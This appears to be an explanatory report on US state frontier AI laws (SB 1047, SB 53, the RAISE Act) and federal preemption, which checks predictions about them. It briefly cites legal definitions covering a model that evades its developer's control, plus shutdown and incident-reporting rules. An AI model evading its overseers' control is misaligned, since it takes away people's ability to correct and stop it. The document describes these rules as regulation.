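# Predictions about US State Frontier AI Laws: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Federal Preemption

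## What these laws regulate and how the predictions are checked

Frontier AI laws are statutes that put duties on the companies developing the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California's legislature passed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California then enacted a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved its own bill in 2026. Congress has enacted nothing comparable, though the Trump administration and House members of both parties have worked on ways to override the state laws. People on every side made predictions, often confident ones, including that companies would face conflicting state rules, that a single national rule would save the government hundreds of billions of dollars, and that industry would use a federal override to have state laws struck down in court.

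### Why the largest models, and how a statute finds them

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

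The developer of such a model can test it for dangerous abilities before release and guard its weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) against theft. A hospital or bank that rents the model can do little about these risks, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. SB 1047 would also have applied to firms that rent out computing power and to auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules.

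California's legislators limited the law to the biggest developers, writing that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The size limit therefore reflects a judgement about where the danger lies now, which could go out of date.

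A law aimed at the most dangerous AI models needs a measurable test so that companies can tell whether their models are covered. Most of these bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations per second would take over 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. CSIS traces the US bills' high thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

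Training compute serves as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, points to the link between training compute and benchmark scores. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) bases the proxy on scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve with more training, and calls it simple but imprecise. Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because they exempt nearly everyone. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

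A fixed compute threshold that covers only frontier models now may cover many more models within a few years. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds* reported no known model above 10^26 operations. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cited estimates of two public models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It projected a median of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, by extrapolating from existing trends.

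A compute threshold can also miss capable models, because better data and more efficient algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats compute as a first filter, to be followed by evaluation. Outsiders also can't easily tell which developers are over the threshold. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations but labels the figure speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the legal threshold. SB 53 addresses some of these problems by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

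The revenue threshold does a different job. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is no measure of danger. It is a rough measure of who can pay for compliance staff, and the affiliate rule stops a rich parent company from housing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The two tests work together:

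- A company with billions in revenue that trains only smaller models falls outside the law.
- A start-up that trains above 10^26 on investors' money, before it has many customers, is a frontier developer with the lighter duties.
- A company over both lines is a large frontier developer and carries all of them.

A revenue threshold seems weakest for start-ups, since a young laboratory could have a very capable model and little income. Some drafters have used spending instead. The New York and Michigan bills of mid-2025 applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, keeps the 10^26 compute threshold for its lowest tier. Its next tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over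 three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales.

### The recurring tools

Liability is the heaviest burden these laws can place on developers. A statute can make a developer pay for harm its model causes, or it can impose a duty of care, which requires the developer to take reasonable precautions and leaves a court to judge after an incident whether it did. SB 1047 would have created new liability for "critical harms," one of its most controversial provisions according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings.

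A lighter requirement is for the developer to publish a framework on its website describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Leading companies were already doing this voluntarily. The laws make it compulsory, and SB 53 also requires the company to follow its framework. Incident reporting rules give developers a deadline to notify a state office of serious incidents, such as harm following a theft of model weights or a loss of control. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's compliance or its models. Whistleblower protection bars retaliation against employees who report dangers, and fines help enforce the other duties.

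A transparency-only law makes developers publish and report but sets no safety standard for the model itself. CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them state bills, and found that all nine required developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. The nine differed on audits. New York's legislators dropped mandatory third-party evaluation before the final text, California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and Illinois's kept it. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS, the most burdensome proposals failed and the moderate ones became law, which affects what anyone can learn from the predictions.

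### Preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes the forms this takes. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law on some subject. In conflict preemption, which is implied, a court finds either that a company cannot obey both laws or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts also recognise field preemption, where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate. The Supreme Court sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but it has applied that presumption inconsistently.

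Express preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from going further than the federal rule. Federal meat-inspection law forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules on that ground even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. A floor displaces only weaker state rules. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones. Duke University (2022) describes a floor as express preemption plus a savings clause, which protects stricter state law.

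As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, proposed a federal floor instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

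A federal floor may not satisfy those who want one rulebook, since a company would still have to meet every stricter state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, asked for a consistent standard across all 50 states. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption.

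A moratorium bans states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not Congress replaces them, while a federal standard supplies a replacement rule. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyses a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). House Republican leaders were considering preemption again that November, possibly through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Center for American Progress).

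The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would have frozen state laws on model development for three years. It would also have required large developers to write risk plans and report incidents, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. The freeze would not have covered state laws of general application or laws on how people deploy and use AI, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes.

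President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money, but it did not impose a moratorium or set a federal standard. The department's lawyers still need a constitutional provision or an existing federal law to sue under, and Ropes & Gray expects their likely legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court (*Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

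### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

State and federal moves overlapped throughout. The White House also intervened in individual states. In Utah, for example, it opposed a Republican's bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A California senator, Scott Wiener, introduces SB 1047 | Phillips-Robins and Singer |
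| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | CSIS |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 enters the California legislature | AGORA |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Phillips-Robins and Singer |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate strikes the ten-year moratorium, 99 to 1 | Broadband Breakfast |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan proposes limiting AI funds for states with onerous AI rules | CSIS |
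| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
| 17 November 2025 | Reports emerge that House Republican leaders are considering preemption again | Center for American Progress |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act | CSIS |
| 9 January 2026 | The Justice Department sets up its AI Litigation Task Force | Washington Legal Foundation |
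| 12 February 2026 | The White House declares Utah's HB 286 "unfixable"; the bill later dies | Broadband Breakfast |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes its framework for a federal AI law | Broadband Breakfast |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act before any court rules on the suits against it | Broadband Breakfast |
| 4 June 2026 | House members release the Great American AI Act draft | Axios |
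| By mid-2026 | Illinois approves SB 315, with mandatory audits | CSIS |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on a preemption statement | Broadband Breakfast |
| 23 July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor | Broadband Breakfast |
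| 1 December 2026 | Schruers, Butler and a Utah legislator debate preemption in Washington | Keith |

### Scoring a prediction

Checking a prediction starts with establishing who made it, when, in what words, and about which version of which bill. The version matters because the bills changed so much between drafts. For example, a warning about mandatory audits in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 may not apply to the law that passed.

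Much of what people said was not a forecast. Butler called the December 2025 executive order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", which is a value judgement that no later event could settle. Rep. Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". This would have been a forecast if he had said roughly how many states would pass conflicting rules, and by when.

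Lobbying claims are harder to sort because they often come with numbers. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Under CCIA's assumptions, about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Nobody can observe the saving directly because it is the difference between outcomes with and without preemption. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, which anyone can check. It seems best to use the checkable claims in such documents and treat the headline figure as advocacy.

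Each remaining prediction gets one of four verdicts, as of early December 2026. "Borne out" means the predicted thing happened, and "not borne out" means it did not happen in the time predicted. "Untestable" covers predictions whose condition never arose, typically because a governor vetoed the bill or its sponsors dropped the clause. "Still open" means the condition or the deadline may yet arrive, as with the forecast of 81 models by the end of 2028. A statement that something "could" happen is compatible with every outcome, so it gets no verdict unless the speaker gave some idea of how likely it was.

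The untestable predictions are mostly about the strictest proposals, because those are the ones that failed. These predictions could still be right. If opponents' warnings about SB 53 prove wrong, that is only weak evidence against their warnings about SB 1047, which was a much stricter bill.

On 10 July 2025 Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that, given the size of the states involved, the laws they enact "are likely to influence what happens beyond their borders". A fair test is whether other legislatures took up provisions that California or New York had enacted first. Utah's HB 286, in early 2026, used the 10^26 compute threshold, a $500 million revenue line and a 15-day deadline for incident reports, all of which are in SB 53. The compute threshold is weak evidence, since Biden's order had already used it, but the other two matches are hard to attribute to chance. HB 286 failed, but CSIS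 finds the same core structure in the Illinois bill and reports that the state bills are inspiring a possible federal one. The prediction was borne out, though a claim of "influence" is easy to satisfy.

The other example comes from a letter of 16 June 2026, in which 203 state lawmakers opposed the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, they warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to get state laws overturned. This forecast is definite about who would act, what they would do and how likely it was, but its verdict is untestable because the draft never became law and no company could sue under it. Its lead authors introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month with a differently worded clause. If Congress does enact a freeze, the same warning about the new statute would count as a new prediction,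 with an open verdict.

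## SB 1047: what the 2024 bill required and what each side predicted

SB 1047 never became law, so most forecasts about its effects can't be tested. But some of the most prominent claims in 2024 were about what the bill said, such as who could go to jail under it, and these can be checked against the text. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, made his largest changes on 15 August 2024. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate passed it the next day.

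### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled bill, meaning the final text that both chambers sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It put duties on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027 a model could qualify in two ways:

- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million.
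- A developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

Under either route, a model had to meet both a compute condition and a cost condition. "Cost" meant only the market price of the computing power, as the developer reasonably assessed it, so salaries and office rent didn't count. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

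The cost condition weakens the common criticism that the bill would cover more and more companies as computing got cheaper. If prices fell far enough, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. SB 53 has no training-cost condition, so falling prices bring more models over its threshold.

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill gave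 no number for "mass casualties", whereas SB 53 later specified more than 50 people.

### What developers had to do

Most of SB 1047's requirements applied before training started. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was complying. The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and publish a redacted copy.

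Full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and shutting down every copy under the developer's control. The bill required developers to consider that a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but did not require a licence or advance approval from the state.

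The standard for much of this was "reasonable care", which comes from ordinary negligence law. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these was conclusive, so a developer that did what its competitors did would have had a decent defence but could still have lost.

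After release the duties continued:

- From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report.
- The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.
- The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included theft of the weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

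The bill barred retaliation against employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even about a model too small to be covered by the bill's other provisions. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability to customers.

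### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener's amendments removed several of the provisions that opponents had attacked most. The list below follows Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, but his account matches the enrolled text.

| Subject | Before 15 August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of compliance | Developer certifies under penalty of perjury | An executive signs a statement, with no perjury clause |
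| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Main civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold plus $10 million in cost |
| Protocols and audit reports | Developer sends them to the new division | Developer publishes redacted copies |
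| Court orders | Bill names shutdown and deletion as remedies | Bill names no particular order |
| Cloud computing prices | Uniform price schedule | No requirement |

Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had asked for amendments in July and judged the amended bill to be about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It also thought the state's binding rules for auditors might draw audits away from the core safety questions.

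Other critics thought no amendment of this kind could save the bill. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, published a coalition letter that called the changes good-faith efforts but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also acknowledged improvements but still found substantial problems in the bill's basic construction. The amendments addressed the complaints about perjury and the new agency, but not the disagreement over whether a state should regulate developers at all.

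### Who took which side

Start-up investors organised much of the early opposition. In June 2024, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator wrote a letter opposing the bill that about 140 AI start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a campaign website claiming that the bill would hand China the lead in AI, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) in July that the bill was not among the sensible proposals for regulating AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in an opinion article on 6 August that it would punish developers and hold back open-source and academic research.

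Members of Congress then opposed the bill too, which was unusual for state legislation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Nanette Díaz Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They sent that letter before the Assembly committee adopted the amendments, so they were objecting to the stricter version. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Lofgren told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

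Some of the largest AI companies objected too. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August, quoting Lofgren and citing Pelosi's warning that the bill could stifle innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made a similar prediction the next day. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

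Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, had endorsed the bill by 1 July. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined them in an August letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had publicly criticised the company's opposition. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, warning that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, wrote in a post reproduced by iSideWith that California should "probably" pass the bill.

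Most of these endorsements were judgements about danger and what is reasonable to ask of companies. They contained few forecasts of what would happen if the bill passed, so the supporters' accuracy is harder to score than the opponents'.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

The claim that developers could go to jail came from the bill's perjury clause. Y Combinator's letter, which Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted on 23 June, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. a16z's podcast page *SB 1047* claimed more narrowly that developers could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published in Ng's newsletter The Batch, also said developers might be jailed, because they would have to swear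 that they met requirements that even experts could not interpret.

Y Combinator was wrong about the bill as it stood in June. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so honest mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model are not perjury, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in a letter of 1 July. The podcast page was more accurate, because a developer who deliberately lied in the certification could have faced prosecution.

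In its 2 August reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) raised a more careful version of the worry about perjury. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, accepted that perjury requires wilfulness and knowledge of the facts. But he noted that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody knew how to measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote danger. He expected lawyers to tell start-ups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. That seems plausible, and companies already do something like it in financial disclosures, but it is a much milder harm than jailing people for failing to foresee misuse.

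The argument over jail effectively ended on 15 August. The jail claim is false for the bill the legislature passed, which has no perjury clause and only civil penalties. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement might have faced charges under California's existing law on filing false documents with public agencies, but SB 1047 did not create that offence.

### Were start-ups covered?

Wiener argued that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". Ramaswamy disagreed and gave several reasons, some of which hold up better than others.

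He argued that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, citing start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, and a company can raise that much without spending it all on one training run. Training also had to use more than 10^26 operations for the bill to cover the model.

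He also argued that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way," because the definition of a "covered model derivative" set no minimum size. The definition did include even unmodified copies, but the duties fell on developers, and the enrolled bill counted someone who adapted an existing model as a developer only above the fine-tuning thresholds. The bill defined derivatives so that the original developer would consider what others might do with copies of its model.

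Wiener's claim was also too simple. The bill exempted developers of smaller models, but it had no exemption based on a company's age or revenue. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups in its report on the amendments, and the bill plainly targeted both. A new company with enough investment to train a model large enough to be covered would have had the same duties as Google.

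Ramaswamy also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would likely at least triple within the year. However, 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Original training runs had to exceed 10^26, and Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached that level. Estimates from April 2025 put two public models above 10^26, which suggests that the number grew from zero to two. Ramaswamy was also virtually certain that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of start-ups, but that prediction cannot be tested.

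### A worked example: fine-tuning an open model

In August 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the obvious choice for a start-up that wanted to build its product by fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use. Meta reported training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold of 10^26. It was therefore not a covered model, and nobody who fine-tuned it would have had duties under the bill, however much they spent.

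Now suppose that Meta later released a covered model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of text. If the start-up fine-tunes on a billion tokens, it uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations.

The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 is 12,500 times higher. For the cost, assume that a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, which is roughly realistic for 2024. The job then takes about 1,700 chip-hours and costs $5,000. Larger jobs on the same assumptions look like this:

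| Text used for fine-tuning | Operations | Computing cost | Is the start-up a "developer"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | $5,000 | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | $500,000 | No |
| 3 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | $15 million | No, because it is under the compute threshold |
| 13 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^25 | $65 million | Yes |

The start-up would have to spend over $60 million on computing to fine-tune one model before the bill applied to it. That much fine-tuning would use about as much text as developers use to train a large model from scratch. The $10 million condition would become the stricter of the two only if chip rental fell below about 50 cents an hour. Different assumptions would change these figures, but not by the factor of thousands needed for the bill to cover an ordinary start-up.

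Calvin presents the $10 million condition as a protection for small developers. At 2024 prices it added little, since the compute threshold already excluded them. It served mainly as a guarantee for the future, because starting in 2027 the state agency could lower the compute threshold but could not change the dollar amount.

The bill could still have affected the start-up indirectly. If the start-up rented a model instead of downloading one, a court order against the developer could have cut off its access, as Ramaswamy warned. It could fine-tune an open model only if a large company was still willing to publish one.

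### Would open-weight releases have ended?

Y Combinator warned in a letter that the shutdown and safety-testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development", a phrase Wiener quotes in his reply. The reasoning was that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't switch off their copies, so a law requiring a shutdown capability for every copy would make open release impossible.

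Wiener answered that he had never intended this and had already amended the bill to make that clear. Ramaswamy was not convinced. He read the early August text as requiring a shutdown capability for the original model whether or not the developer still controlled it, and for modified copies only if the developer controlled them. The enrolled bill cannot be read that way. It limits full shutdown to training, to covered models "controlled by a developer" and to derivatives that the developer controls, so a developer could release weights without breaking the rule.

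The rest of the bill still made open release riskier than keeping a model private. Developers had to consider in their tests how others might modify a model, and their duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives. A developer might have been liable, for example, if someone downloaded its model, removed the safeguards and used it in a cyberattack on a power grid, provided the model had materially enabled the attack. The developer would have had no way to withdraw the downloaded copy. The August amendments softened this a little. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model without its help.

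The bill's final definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million, up to the compute threshold, but read literally, it oddly left out copies fine-tuned for less, which are the kind most people make. This might have reduced the developer's responsibility for those cheaper copies, although the developer's tests still had to cover modifications of every kind. It is hard to know how a court would have interpreted the definition.

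So the bill did not ban open-weight models, but it gave their developers a reason to hesitate. No one can test whether Meta or any other developer would have stopped publishing weights, because that depended on how the companies' lawyers would have judged the liability, and they never had to decide.

### Would companies have left California?

Nearly every opponent predicted some kind of departure from California. Y Combinator wrote of a "massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Ramaswamy thought it likely that developers would build their products elsewhere rather than accept the shutdown requirement. Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps* adds that she thought the state could become as unattractive to AI companies as Europe. OpenAI's chief strategy officer,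 Jason Kwon, made the least hedged prediction, writing that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave the state.

Y Combinator's version depended on the legal claim that companies outside California would be free of the burden. Wiener called this false, saying the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. If he was right, a company that moved to Texas would not escape the bill unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

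However, the enrolled bill doesn't contain Wiener's rule. It defines a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, and never mentions doing business in California. Ramaswamy had noticed the same gap in the earlier text. California courts presume that a state law applies only within the state, so he concluded that a company could escape the law by moving its work elsewhere. He also argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that out-of-state developers could ignore it. A court would have had to settle how far the law reached, so his conclusion can't be tested, and neither can his prediction that constitutional challenges would tie the law up in litigation.

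Both sides also appealed to history. Wiener wrote that people always predict an exodus when California regulates and that "it never works out that way", pointing to the state's privacy law and San Francisco's recovery after the pandemic. Ramaswamy listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere, including Tesla, HP and Apple. He also noted that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union, a rich market, because of its rules. That example is the most relevant, but it supports Lofgren's worry about unreleased models better than the claim that engineers would move. Tesla and HP left before SB 1047 was drafted, so their moves are weak evidence of the bill's likely effect.

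All of these forecasts are untestable, including Wiener's prediction that nobody would leave.

### The supporters' claims

In his July letter, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed in its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred, but the bill's text contradicts this. One of the August amendments removed civil penalties for violations that had caused no harm, so the July version must have allowed them. Even the final bill allowed a suit over an imminent threat, and a violation that injured one person, which is far less than a catastrophe, could lead to a penalty. This gives some support to a16z's complaint that the bill expanded liability.

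His claim that large laboratories had already promised to do safety testing was better supported, since the leading companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. But Anthropic noted in its letter that some companies had still not adopted a safety protocol, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests.

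Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected compliance costs to be manageable for a company like itself, and it expected that linking liability to the quality of a developer's protocol would push companies to write better ones. Neither forecast can be tested because the bill never became law. Anthropic was well placed to estimate its own costs, but it already had a protocol, so the bill would have required more of competitors that did not.

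Two of Anthropic's other forecasts did not depend on the bill. On 21 August 2024 it wrote that AI systems could develop capabilities open to serious misuse in cyberattacks and biology, "potentially in as little as 1-3 years". This report does not judge that forecast, because it only says what could happen. The second was a concern that Congress would not act within that time. OpenAI's letter of the same day, by contrast, asked for federal rules in place of state ones and pointed to President Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had enacted nothing comparable to SB 1047. Anthropic's three years run until August 2027, so its forecast about Congress is still open, but events so far have matched its concern.

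## The 2024 veto: what it was expected to lead to and what followed

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign SB 1047, veto it or let it become law without his signature. He vetoed it on 29 September and gave his reasons in writing. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, so readers can compare those reasons with a bill he accepted.

### Betting on the signature

California governors veto roughly 15% of bills, according to the forum thread *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. Its participants wondered why the estimate for SB 1047 was so much higher. One answer was that Newsom wanted to be president and cared more than state legislators did about the views of national Democrats.

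On the betting site Polymarket, the chance that the bill would become law fell from 46% to 20% on 17 September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024). That day Newsom said he was undecided and worried about the bill's "chilling effect". The market had 519 traders, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* (2024). On the play-money site Manifold, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* stood at one point at 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law without a signature.

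Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill, thought the governor's remarks had made the veto obvious and that the markets reacted too slowly. The traders correctly expected a veto, but one event can't show whether 20% was a better estimate than 5%. The last forecast on Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) was 1%, but the question stayed open until the day after the veto, so that forecast may only reflect news of the veto.

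Mowshowitz also used the dates to test the claim that SB 1047 threatened the AI industry. If it did, he argued, shares of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, should have jumped on 17 September and again on the first trading day after the veto. He found no substantial movement on either day. This is a weak test because it could easily miss a moderate effect. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 5%, a fall of 26 percentage points in its chance of becoming law should have raised the shares by about 1.3%, an ordinary day's movement for Nvidia. The result counts against predictions of a disaster for the whole industry, but it can't rule out smaller costs or harm to start-ups, which have no public share price.

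### What the polls measured

| Poll of Californian voters | Date in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Early August | 65% | 25% |
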